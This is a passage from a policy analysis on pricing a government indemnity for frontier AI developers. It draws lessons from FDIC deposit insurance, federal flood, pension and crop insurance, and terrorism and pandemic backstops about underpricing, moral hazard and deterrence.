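*Effectiveness of Capital Regulation at U.S. Commercial Banks* (Hovakimian and Kane, 2000) used an option model to test whether banks could still gain by shifting risk to the government between 1985 and 1994. It found that large banks did shift risk, and that the 1991 reforms reduced the incentive without eliminating it. Those reforms introduced risk-based premiums, but they also tightened capital rules and made regulators act sooner against weak banks, so the premiums may account for only a small part of the reduction.

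Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer argued in *Systemic Risk and Deposit Insurance Premiums* (2010) that premiums should reflect the risk of many banks failing together, as well as each bank's own chance of failure. The FDIC recovers less when many banks fail at once, because there are fewer healthy banks to buy their assets. Suppose a failure costs the fund $1 billion in normal times and $3 billion in a crisis, and half of all failures happen in crises. The average cost is then $2 billion, and a premium that assumed normal conditions would cover only half of it.

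Higher interest rates cause losses at many banks at once, because they reduce the value of bonds at every bank that holds them. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026) reports that paper losses on banks' securities rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### The 2023 failures and the special assessment

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They did so in March 2023, and the bank failed. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later.

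Under the usual rules, uninsured depositors would have shared in the losses. On March 12 the Treasury secretary, on the recommendation of the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve, instead invoked an exception for risks to the whole financial system. The FDIC then protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the legal limit of $250,000, which remained in place.

*Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection* (Felton, 2025) put the fund's loss from protecting uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion, about sixteen months of regular premiums from the entire industry at current rates. Premiums from the two failed banks could not have covered it. The banks had roughly $320 billion of assets between them, so even at 30 basis points, the top initial rate in force for 2022, they would have paid less than $1 billion a year combined.

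The law requires the FDIC to recover such a loss from the industry. It did so through a special assessment on other banks over eight quarters. Each banking group paid 3.36 basis points on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion in each of the first seven quarters. The FDIC reduced the rate to 2.97 basis points in the last quarter to avoid collecting too much. A group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid about $265 million in total. The last payment was due on March 30, 2026. If a lawsuit with Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company reduces the loss, banks will get credits against future premiums.

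The special assessment kept the cost off taxpayers but gave banks little incentive to reduce risk. The FDIC calculated each bill from deposits at the end of 2022, before the failures, so no bank could lower its share by becoming safer afterward. Well-run and reckless banks paid the same rate. Banks may now expect to pay for large uninsured deposits after the next crisis, but that is a much weaker incentive than a premium they pay every quarter.

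The same thing could happen to the ceiling on an AI indemnity. If the government promised to cover up to $1 trillion and then paid more after a disaster, the premiums would have been too low.

### How AI developers differ from banks

| | Insured banks | Frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of firms | 4,205 in the third quarter of 2026 | A handful |
| Record of failures | Hundreds of failures in two crises | No catastrophe to learn from |
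| Supervisors' access | Regular examinations and standard quarterly reports | Some disclosure rules and voluntary testing |
| Frequency of loss | Several small losses in most years, with occasional crises | Probably very rare, but potentially enormous |
| Power to close a failing firm | Regulators can seize a bank and sell it | No agency has a comparable power |

In a normal year, thousands of healthy banks easily cover the losses from a few weak ones. In August 2026, a Philadelphia savings bank became the fifth US bank to fail that year, at an expected cost of $5.5 million (Sanneh, 2026, *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*). The banking industry pays about $12 billion a year in premiums. But five AI developers paying $1 billion a year each would need 200 years to cover one $1 trillion disaster.

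AI disasters would provide almost no data for setting premiums. If each of five developers has a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing a disaster, the government should expect to wait about 200 years for the first one. The FDIC has faced a milder version of this problem. Few banks failed in the years before 2006, so it built its small-bank model to predict rating downgrades instead. Too few large banks had failed even by 2011, so it chose the measures in its large-bank scorecard by how well they predicted its own staff's ranking of the banks. An agency that indemnifies AI developers could use near misses and expert rankings. But the FDIC could later check its small-bank method against hundreds of real failures, while the AI agency might never see enough disasters to check its own.

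The power to close a bank matters as much as the premium. A bank's capital usually shrinks before it runs out, and federal law restricts the bank more tightly as its capital falls, so regulators can often step in while the bank still has assets to sell. An AI developer has no equivalent reserve that shrinks as a catastrophe approaches, and it could hold billions of dollars in cash on the day its model caused one. Closing the company also wouldn't retrieve a model that someone had already stolen or published.

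Access is the easiest difference to reduce, because Congress could give examiners a right to inspect developers before any losses occur. The FDIC decided in 1992 that examiners' judgments were generally a better guide to risk than financial reports alone, even though banks' reports are far more standardized than AI developers'. The government could also adapt the FDIC's proposed discount for passing a 48-hour test, charging a developer less if it proved in an unannounced drill that it could quickly shut down a misbehaving model or lock an intruder out of its systems. The government could observe the result directly, though it would still have to guess how much a successful drill reduced the chance of a disaster.

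## Why do public insurance programs undercharge?

Three other federal insurance programs have had more trouble with prices than the FDIC. The National Flood Insurance Program owes the Treasury $22.5 billion, even after Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt. Farmers pay less than half the price the government calculates for their federal crop insurance. The agency that insures private pensions runs two programs. One needed a taxpayer rescue of at least $74 billion. The other was deep in deficit in 2012 but now has a large surplus, so underpricing is not inevitable.

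### Flood insurance

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. It mostly insures homeowners, covering up to $250,000 of damage to a house and $100,000 of damage to belongings (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026, *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance*).

For decades the National Flood Insurance Program came close to covering its costs, although Congress repaid some of its debt in the early 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) shows no debt at the end of 2003. Hurricane Katrina and other storms in 2005 then forced the program to borrow more than $16 billion. By September 2017 it had reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion, and Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt so that the program could pay claims from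 three more hurricanes. Today's policyholders pay the interest on the remaining debt from past floods, which is about $619 million a year, or roughly $135 per policy.

The law requires FEMA to charge many customers less than their risk warrants. This is better evidence that premiums were too low than a large debt is, since an insurer that charges fair premiums can also run out of money after an extreme year. In *Flood Risk Mitigation*, Cackley (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that 66 percent of policies had discounted premiums at the end of 2022. GAO estimated that these discounts cost the program $2.7 billion in 2023.

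In 2012 Congress tried to end many of the discounts on federal flood insurance. The Biggert-Waters Act phased some out over several years and ended others as soon as the owner sold the house. Some owners faced very large premium increases and complained, as did builders and real estate agents. In 2014 Congress repealed much of the reform, refunded some of the increases and limited yearly increases to 18 percent for most primary homes.

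FEMA later improved its risk estimates without a change in the law. Risk Rating 2.0 prices each property individually instead of relying mainly on broad flood zones. FEMA began using it for new policies in October 2021 and was using it for all policies by April 2023. About 66 percent of premiums rose in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*.

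The 18 percent cap on annual increases still applies to existing customers, however. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 a year and the full-risk premium is $4,000. The bill doesn't reach $4,000 until the ninth increase, and by then the program has collected about $17,000 too little. GAO expected 95 percent of policies to reach their full-risk premiums only in 2037, after a total shortfall of $26.7 billion. The cap also delays the savings from reducing risk. If the homeowner elevates the house and its full-risk premium falls to $2,000, this year's bill stays the same, and the owner saves money only in later years.

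The program had roughly 5 million policies when the new pricing began and 4.58 million in December 2025. Higher premiums probably drove some customers away, but enrollment had been falling since 2009. Decades of discounts hadn't produced wide coverage. Phillis and Wildeman report that federal policies cover 2.4 percent of properties, while 8.4 percent face severe or extreme flood risk. Outdated maps are part of the reason, because they determine which borrowers have to buy insurance. Walton (2026), in *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*, reports that GAO wants Congress to require more at-risk homes to carry flood insurance.

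### Pension insurance

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) protects workers whose private pension plans can't pay what they promised. It runs one program for single-employer plans and another for multiemployer plans, which several companies fund under union contracts. Congress sets the premiums for both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) gives this year's premium rates. A single employer pays $111 for each person in its plan, plus $52 for every $1,000 by which the plan's assets fall short of the benefits workers have earned. The second charge can't exceed $751 per person.

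This formula reflects only part of the risk. Two companies that each have 10,000 people in their plans and a $50 million shortfall both pay $3.7 million, even if one is highly profitable and the other is close to bankruptcy. The premium also doesn't depend on how riskily a plan invests. Once the shortfall passes about $14,400 per person, the company reaches the $751 limit and pays nothing extra if the shortfall grows. Below that limit, though, the charge gives employers a strong reason to fund their plans, since it costs them 5.2 percent of the shortfall every year.

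The two programs have had very different results.

| End of fiscal year | Single-employer program | Multiemployer program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | $29.1 billion deficit | $5.2 billion deficit |
| 2017 | $10.9 billion deficit | $65.1 billion deficit |
| 2020 | $15.5 billion surplus | $63.7 billion deficit |
| 2021 | $30.9 billion surplus | $0.5 billion surplus |
| 2025 | $62.2 billion surplus | $2.6 billion surplus |

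The single-employer program recovered because its investments did well and Congress raised premiums. The flat premium was only $35 per person in 2012. Strong companies have probably subsidized weak ones throughout, but the program as a whole now collects enough.

The multiemployer program never had a comparable source of income. It charges $40 per person, no matter how poorly funded the plan is. At the end of 2020 it had $3.1 billion of assets against $66.9 billion of expected obligations. At its 2025 premium income of $426 million a year, it would have needed about 150 years to fill the gap.

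PBGC expected the multiemployer fund to run out around 2026. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 then gave taxpayers' money directly to troubled plans, in an amount PBGC estimated at $74 billion to $91 billion. The fund has since had a surplus, mostly because the rescue means PBGC no longer expects to support many of those plans. The premium will rise to $52 in 2031, but it still won't depend on a plan's condition.

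Under the law that created PBGC, the United States is not liable for the agency's obligations. Congress still paid when the alternative was deep cuts to retired workers' pensions.

### Crop insurance

For federal crop insurance, the Agriculture Department calculates a premium that should cover expected claims plus a reserve, and the government pays part of it for the farmer. Private companies sell the policies and share the gains and losses with the government.

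The calculated premiums have been fairly accurate overall. The usual target is 88 cents of claims for each dollar of premium, and the program has largely met it over the past 20 years, according to *Crop Insurance Loss Performance and Impacts on Farmer Net Support by Crop* (Monaco, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). But the errors for individual crops were large. Meeting the target for each crop and county would have required total premiums over those years to be $12.4 billion lower for corn, $15.2 billion lower for soybeans, and $7.5 billion higher for cotton.

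The larger discount comes from the subsidy. The Congressional Budget Office's *USDA Farm Programs* (2026) projects total crop insurance premiums of $20.5 billion for the 2026 crop year, with farmers paying $7.8 billion and the government $12.6 billion, or 62 percent. The program would cost taxpayers about $14.7 billion, including $5.1 billion for insurers' expenses and profits. *Cashing in on Crop Insurance* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, calculates that over ten years farmers received $2.14 in claims for every dollar they paid in premiums.

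A percentage subsidy also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If a farmer pays 38 percent of the premium, a precaution that lowers the full premium by $100 saves the farmer only $38. In the running example, an AI developer could buy a $200 million safety measure that cuts its full premium by $500 million. With the same subsidy, it would save only $190 million, so it wouldn't buy the measure.

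When the government raised the subsidy rate for one type of additional crop insurance in 2025, the insured area rose from 15.6 million acres to 61.8 million in a year, farmdoc daily (2025) reported. That shows that subsidies change how much insurance farmers buy, but not what they grow.

Yu, Smith and Sumner (2018), in *Effects of Crop Insurance Premium Subsidies on Crop Acreage*, used changes in federal policy to test how premium subsidies affect planting. Across about 180,000 observations, each covering one crop in one county in one year, a 10 percent increase in a crop's premium subsidy raised its acreage by 0.43 percent. The subsidy is a small part of what a crop earns, and per dollar the response was larger than earlier studies had found for crop prices. One explanation is that a subsidy also leads farmers to buy more insurance, which makes income from the crop steadier.

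Yu and Sumner (2018), in *Effects of subsidized crop insurance on crop choices*, describe a related way that subsidies could increase risk. Without insurance, farmers can protect themselves by growing several crops or taking other jobs. Subsidized insurance makes these precautions less necessary and raises the expected return on risky crops. This is good evidence that underpriced insurance can expand a risky activity, but weaker evidence that farmers take less care of the crops they have planted.

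### Testing the explanations

The usual political explanation is that a few people gain a lot from low premiums while the cost to each taxpayer is too small to notice. Crop insurance fits this explanation well. The economist Vincent Smith studied major changes to the program in 1989, 1994 and 2000, and concluded that farm groups and crop insurers had formed coalitions to support them at taxpayers' expense. Banks that lend to farmers also gained.

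This explanation also fits the 2014 reversal on flood insurance. A homeowner whose premium is about to rise by thousands of dollars has good reason to call a member of Congress. Few people knew about the $2.7 billion shortfall in 2023, which cost about $20 per American household.

But employers with pension plans are organized too, and Congress more than tripled their flat premium. Part of the reason may be that higher pension premiums count as federal revenue, so Congress can use them on paper to offset unrelated spending. Employers and some members of Congress have complained about this. Federal accounting rules can therefore push a premium up as well as down.

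An underpriced flood insurance policy looks like income when FEMA sells it, and the loss appears only after a flood. Better accounting might help there, but it would do much less for crop insurance, where the subsidy already appears in the budget every year. Congress expanded that subsidy in 2025 anyway. Congressional Research Service (2026) found that projected ten-year spending on crop insurance rose from $131.9 billion to $155.5 billion in about a year, though the two projections cover slightly different periods. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Updated Farm Bill Math Confirms Challenging Farm Economy* attributes the increase to the 2025 law. The law is probably not the only cause, since farmdoc daily cites an official estimate of only $4.4 billion for its effect on premium subsidies.

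Setting rates by law makes them slow to change, but not necessarily low. Both pension premiums are set by statute, and only one was disastrously low. Flood insurance is underpriced because a statutory limit on increases prevents FEMA from charging prices it has already calculated.

Affordability is a concern for some flood insurance customers, because the places with high risk and little insurance tend to be poorer. But the flood discounts don't depend on income, so wealthy owners can get them too. In July 2023 GAO recommended that Congress help people who can't afford their premiums and let everyone else's rise faster, but Congress had not done this by February 2026. The crop subsidy is also poorly targeted, because it pays a percentage of the premium and so gives the most money to the farms that buy the most insurance.

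After decades of low premiums in the multiemployer program, affordability became a much stronger argument against raising them. A single charge to close the 2020 deficit would have been about $5,700 for each of the 11.1 million people covered, and many of the weakest plans couldn't have paid that. A higher premium would have been far more useful when most plans were healthy.

Relief after a loss can be both a cause and a result of underpricing. The canceled flood debt and the pension rescue came after premiums had proved too low, but people who expect relief are less willing to pay full price beforehand. Supporters of crop insurance subsidies long argued that insured farmers wouldn't need emergency aid. Yet in 2000 Congress agreed to both, with $8.2 billion to reduce premiums and $5.5 billion in direct payments that would arrive shortly before the congressional elections, as Insurance Journal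 (2000) reported. The Agriculture Department still makes direct payments for some production losses alongside insurance, according to Congressional Research Service (2026).

### A handful of rich developers

Affordability would be a weak reason to undercharge AI developers as rich as Anthropic. A small developer might struggle to pay, but that is a poor reason to charge it less if its models are as dangerous as a larger company's.

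The benefits of undercharging would be more concentrated under AI indemnification than in any of the three programs. Suppose five developers each owe $1 billion a year in premiums and persuade Congress to halve them. Each could spend $50 million a year on lobbying and still save $450 million. The shortfall would cost each American household about $19 a year. Taxpayers would also be reminded of the shortfall less often than they are with flood insurance, because there might be no claim for decades.

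Developers would probably also argue that a premium helps foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones. This may be the hardest argument for Congress to resist, since nobody can easily measure how much a premium slows a company, and the government uses these companies' models for defense. The argument is much weaker for a premium of $1 billion a year than for a charge that covers extinction risk.

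Insurers could support or oppose accurate pricing. Trout lists lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce losses, and an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want safer customers. But crop insurers supported larger subsidies, which bring them more business at taxpayers' expense. An AI program that paid private insurers to sell policies while the state bore most of the large losses could create a similar alliance between insurers and developers.

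Congress would also face some pressure to charge more. Five rich companies are an attractive source of revenue, and voters who worry about AI might support charging them. But Congress might then base premiums on how much money it needed rather than on how much risk each developer created.

### Safeguards for rate-setting

The most obvious defense against undercharging is to let an independent agency set the price. Crop insurance shows that an agency can calculate premiums fairly well, although Congress can still undo the result with a subsidy. It also shows the weakness of a legal standard that applies only to total premiums. An AI agency could collect the right total from the industry while overcharging the safest developer and undercharging the most dangerous one, just as crop insurance overcharged soybeans and undercharged cotton.

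Britain's Pension Protection Fund, which protects members of failed company pensions, is more independent than PBGC because it sets its own levy within legal limits. It has large reserves and charged no conventional levy for 2025/26 or 2026/27, according to Actuarial Post's *PPF Annual Report 2025/26 shows delivery progress*. Charging no levy may be reasonable for a fund that only needs to pay claims, but an AI agency that did the same would repeat the FDIC's mistake of tying premiums to the size of its fund. The agency should have a legal duty to charge for expected harm, whatever its reserves.

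The price of private reinsurance can provide an outside check on an agency's estimates. FEMA made its first large reinsurance purchase in 2017 and collected the full $1.04 billion after Hurricane Harvey. But knowing the price doesn't help much if the law prevents FEMA from passing it on to customers.

Automatic adjustment has a mixed record. PBGC's flat premiums rise each year with average wages, so Congress doesn't have to vote on every increase. But wages have little to do with the risk that a pension plan fails. The gradual increases under FEMA's new system do follow risk, and they have lasted longer than the steeper ones that Congress passed in 2012 and mostly repealed in 2014. One comparison isn't enough to show that gradual increases are politically safer, and they would suit AI badly even if they were. If a developer's risk tripled after a new model, an 18 percent annual cap would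 delay the full premium for seven years.

Limits on a program's borrowing have been much less effective. The flood program could borrow only $1.5 billion before Hurricane Katrina. Congress raised the limit to more than $20 billion within seven months of the storm and to $30.4 billion in 2013. Each increase was probably sensible once people had valid claims, which is why a limit can't make up for premiums that were too low.

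Expiration dates, which Trout would include in the AI program, have not forced reform either. Congress passed 35 short-term extensions of the flood program between late 2017 and March 2026, and its latest extension runs only until December 11, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026), from the home builders' trade group NAHB. None of the 35 raised the borrowing limit or provided extra money. If the program expired, it could not sell new policies, so Congress has a strong reason to extend it quickly and postpone the argument about prices.

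A more promising safeguard is to set premiums by risk and provide any help with paying them separately, as GAO recommended for flood insurance. An AI agency could publish each developer's full premium, and Congress could vote separately on any relief. Crop insurance suggests that making the relief visible wouldn't be enough to keep it small. Any relief should be a fixed rebate rather than a percentage discount, which would weaken developers' incentive to take care.

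## What do terrorism and pandemic backstops show?

The flood, pension and crop programs all charge something in advance, though often too little. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program charges insurers nothing for federal cover until after an attack, while Britain and France charge for similar cover beforehand. The United States has no such program for pandemics, and Congress paid for relief in 2020 instead. Insurers have sold terrorism cover widely since the US program began, which is encouraging for AI. But the program mostly protects the insurers of businesses that terrorists attack, whereas an AI indemnity would protect the company that caused the harm.

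### How the US program pays

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks led insurers to exclude terrorism. According to the U.S. Treasury, the program pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that someone committed a violent or dangerous act to coerce the public or influence the government, and that the act caused at least $5 million of losses. The government pays nothing until insured losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a calendar year.

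Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year, counting only the types of commercial insurance in the program. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. If an insurer loses *L* and its premiums were *P*, then for losses above the deductible:

federal payment = 0.8 × (*L* − 0.2*P*)

Federal payments stop once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing beyond that point either, so the damaged businesses bear the rest.

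Afterward comes recoupment, in which the government recovers its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance. Let *U* be the losses that insurers paid without reimbursement, and let *R* be $58.7 billion (the 2026 figure) or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. If *U* is less than *R*, the Treasury must collect:

surcharges = 1.4 × (*R* − *U*)

Suppose an attack affects insurers with $100 billion of relevant premiums, and each loses more than its deductible.

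| | $50 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers' deductibles | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Insurers' 20 percent share above the deductibles | $6 billion | $16 billion |
| Federal payment | $24 billion | $64 billion |
| Mandatory surcharges afterward | $33.6 billion | $31.8 billion |
| Federal gain or loss, ignoring interest | $9.6 billion gain | $32.2 billion loss |

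The government makes money on the smaller attack but loses money on the larger one. The Treasury secretary may also recover the remaining $32.2 billion through an optional surcharge, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) notes that this surcharge can't exceed 3 percent of premiums. On the $327 billion of relevant premiums in 2025, that would raise about $9.8 billion a year, so full recovery would take more than three years.

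Every business with a relevant policy pays the surcharge, even if it declined terrorism cover, so the surcharge gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk beforehand. A premium could be low. If the chance of the $100 billion attack were 1 percent a year, the expected federal loss would be $322 million, or about 0.1 percent of those premiums.

The deductible formula also favors captives, which insure their own parent companies. They collect little in premiums relative to the losses they cover, so their deductibles are small. In the Ashburn data center scenario from Treasury's yearly data call, the government would pay about $4.8 billion of the $14.6 billion loss. Captives would receive 46 percent of the federal money but collect only 5 percent of the premiums. An AI program with the same formula would let a developer lower the deductible by insuring itself through a captive at a low premium.

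### Renewal in 2026

The program was supposed to last three years, but Congress extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It now runs until the end of 2027. The Senate passed another extension by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026, and the House passed it 379 to 23 on December 8, according to LegiList's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). Hemenway's *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (2026) reported that the bill then went to President Trump for signature.

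The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) extends the program to 2034 and moves the recoupment deadlines. The bill does not change the trigger, deductibles or federal share, and it adds no premium.

The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the law sets no deadline for such a decision. An earlier House bill would have required the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and to decide within another 90 days, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. An AI program would need a deadline even more, because investigators might take months to establish whether a model caused a disaster.

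### Charging in advance

Britain set up its program, Pool Re, in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. Insurers that join this mutual reinsurer pay premiums for its cover. If Pool Re runs out of money, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs to pay claims, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Under terms agreed in 2015, it paid the Treasury about half of its premium income for this guarantee, plus a share of any surplus.

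Pool Re has built up a fund of more than £6 billion because it collects premiums in advance. It has paid roughly £600 million in claims without needing the guarantee. It also buys reinsurance from private companies, so some investors would lose money before taxpayers did. Its prices have depended partly on location, and it has offered small discounts to customers that take approved security measures. Those discounts resemble a risk-priced premium, although they are probably too small to change much.

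In France, commercial property insurance must include terrorism cover. Insurers share the larger risks through a pool called GAREAT, which charges a percentage of the property premium. The percentage rises with the value insured. A state-owned reinsurer, CCR, sells the pool unlimited cover with a government guarantee.

| | United States | Britain | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the government's cover | Nothing beforehand; surcharges after a loss | Annual payments from Pool Re | Premiums paid to CCR |
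| Public or pooled reserves | None | More than £6 billion | Held by CCR and the pool's members |
| Limit on public cover | 80 percent above deductibles, until losses total $100 billion | None, but Pool Re must repay | None |
| Private participation | Insurers must offer cover; most customers may refuse it | Voluntary for insurers and customers | Compulsory in property policies |

Britain shows that a government can charge for a terrorism guarantee without driving insurers away. But neither European price reflects an individual customer's risk very closely. Pool Re's fund took three decades to build and would cover less than 1 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

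### What the free federal layer did to the market

Insurers credit the US program with reviving their market. The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property has fallen by about 80 percent since the program began, and that the share of customers buying it has risen by about 130 percent. The Congressional Research Service reports that between 60 and 80 percent of customers now have terrorism cover, depending on the measure.

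That before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for the effect of federal money. The law also requires insurers to offer the cover on terms that don't differ materially from those for other losses. Some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway, because reinsurers had time to rebuild their capital after 2001 and no attack since then has led to a federal payment.

The program's one lapse, from the end of 2014 until Congress revived it 12 days later, is more informative. Insurers had already filed exclusions with state regulators that would take effect if the program expired. According to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, those exclusions made terrorism cover effectively unavailable across the country. Mike Crapo cosponsored the new extension, so this may be exaggerated, but the exclusions suggest that many insurers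 would not have continued on the same terms. The lapse was too short to show what the market would have done after a few years without federal help.

Private insurers have also taken on more of the risk over time. The 2015 law doubled the trigger to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85 to 80 percent, and the U.S. Treasury saw no resulting disruption. This supports the idea that an AI backstop could start large and shrink. However, private reinsurance has grown more slowly for terrorism than for natural disasters. That might be because insurers don't need to buy cover the government gives them free, or because reinsurers still find terrorism too hard to model.

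In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (2011), Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky compared the United States with other countries and concluded that insurers with free federal cover diversified their terrorism risk less. This is consistent with moral hazard. An insurer with many customers in one city could lose a great deal in a single attack, but the government would pay 80 percent of its losses above the deductible.

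The finding has other possible explanations. American insurers have a huge home market, and their largest customers cluster in a few cities that terrorists are likely to target. They must also offer cover, which limits their ability to avoid concentrated risks. A comparison between countries can't easily separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the price of the government's cover. The finding also concerns how insurers choose their customers, so it doesn't show that the insured businesses neglected security.

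Prices give those businesses little reason to improve security. About 31 percent of insurers include terrorism cover in broader policies at no extra charge, much as they did before 2001. From 2003 to 2025 the industry collected about $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums, and none of it paid for the federal layer.

### Why losses everywhere at once defeat pooling

Insurance works best when only a few customers have losses in any year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent annual chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total, a measure of how much it varies, is only about $10 million. With $130 million, the insurer could pay its claims in almost every year.

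Now suppose a pandemic, with the same 1 percent chance each year, would close all 10,000 businesses together. The expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a pandemic year, so it needs $10 billion available from the start. Adding another 10,000 customers doubles that sum and doesn't make the total more predictable.

Partial correlation does much of the same damage. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one customer's loss, *n* is the number of customers and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the average loss is:

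*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the first does not. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the total from about $10 million to $315 million.

Terrorism losses are highly correlated within a city but not across the world. Reinsurers, many of them foreign, paid about two-thirds of the roughly $59 billion (in 2024 dollars) in insured losses from September 11. In a pandemic, insurers in every country would make claims on their reinsurers at the same time. A government can still spread the cost over decades by borrowing after the loss, which no private insurer could do on that scale.

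### The pandemic backstop that Congress didn't pass

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modeled on the terrorism program. Insurers that chose to join would offer cover for business interruption in future pandemics. Once losses passed $250 million, the government would pay 95 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, until the total reached $750 billion.

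Insurers' trade associations opposed the bill because they considered pandemics uninsurable. A 5 percent share of a $750 billion loss would be $37.5 billion, not counting deductibles. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated in 2020 that closures were costing businesses with 100 or fewer employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The entire property and casualty industry had about $800 billion of capital to cover all its risks. The association had an interest in a high estimate, but losses at half its lower figure would still have exhausted that capital in about six months.

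The associations instead proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program. Businesses would buy federal cover in advance for up to 80 percent of their payroll and other operating expenses for three months. A declared emergency would trigger payment automatically, and businesses would not have to prove a loss. Insurers would help sell the cover, and the government would bear all of the risk.

Neither plan passed. Business groups that wanted cover supported Maloney's bill, but the insurers that would have had to sell it did not, and the associations' plan would have made taxpayers pay for all of a large loss. Both plans would also have helped only in a future pandemic, and businesses needed money immediately. Congress had already created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans. With that relief available, lawmakers had less reason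 to settle who should pay in the next pandemic. David Autor and colleagues later estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the program's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

### Matching AI harms to the two templates

A contained cyberattack fits the terrorism template fairly well. Treasury modeled an attack in which hackers revoke the digital certificates that computers use to verify one another. It estimated losses of $1.6 billion in a 1-in-50 year and $13.9 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year for 13 insurers that provide more than 60 percent of reported cyber coverage. Private insurers could plausibly bear much of that, with the government sharing the largest losses. The estimates depend on a model that nobody has tested against an event of this size.

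However, the existing program would leave many AI disasters of the same size uncovered. Certification requires that people acted to coerce the public or the government. An attack by criminals who used AI only to make money would not qualify, nor would a blackout that an AI agent caused by accident. The program also covers only losses that the underlying private policy covers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the federal government might pay little after large nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological attacks because private policies can exclude them. The AI exclusions now spreading through commercial insurance could create the same gap, so an AI version would need to limit exclusions as well as offer reinsurance.

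A global failure is closer to a pandemic. If a fault in one widely used model stopped businesses in many countries at once, insurers and reinsurers would face claims everywhere, and an engineered pandemic would be worse. Layers of private cover like those in several of the 2026 AI proposals could pay some early claims, but they would run out quickly, and the government would have to provide nearly all the money. Automatic payments like those in the insurers' 2020 plan would suit a failure with millions of victims, because checking each loss would take too long.

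### Protecting victims or protecting the developer

Neither backstop was meant to control whoever causes the harm. An office tower's owner can install barriers but can't do much about whether terrorists attack the city, and a restaurant can't prevent a pandemic. Free or cheap public cover therefore does relatively little to discourage precautions. A frontier developer decides how to train, test and secure its models, so giving it the same terms could make a disaster more likely.

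The terrorism program also covers some liability insurance, so the division is imperfect. Liability claims made up about 12 percent of the losses from September 11, according to an industry estimate that the U.S. Treasury cites. But the terrorists were never going to be policyholders, and the program was not meant to influence them.

Recoupment would be a particularly poor substitute for charging developers a premium. If the surcharge fell on all commercial insurance, as it does for terrorism, businesses such as bakeries would help pay for a developer's mistake. A surcharge on developers alone would be fairer, but a few companies could not repay hundreds of billions of dollars quickly, and the one responsible might be bankrupt.

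A government could instead reinsure the victims' insurers without indemnifying the developer. Businesses would receive their money promptly, and their insurers could then sue the developer to recover what they paid. The developer would remain liable up to the value of its assets, and the government could charge it a separate risk-priced premium for harm above that. This would be harder to set up than a copy of the terrorism program, because someone would still have to estimate each developer's risk.

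## Can an indemnified developer still be deterred?

An indemnity protects the company whose decisions determine the risk, so the state has to give that company other reasons to be careful. It can make the developer share the loss, set conditions for cover, refuse to cover reckless conduct, or raise the premium after incidents. It can also recover money after a disaster from the company, its shareholders or its executives. In the running example, most of these penalties are far too weak to make the safety measure worth its cost to the developer, because the disaster is rare and the developer can't lose more than it has. A premium that falls when the developer takes care gives it a much stronger incentive.

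### Sharing the loss

The developer in the example has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. For every $1 billion that the developer would lose in the disaster, the measure saves it an expected $500,000 a year. With a $10 billion retention, the measure is therefore worth $5 million a year to the developer, a fortieth of its cost.

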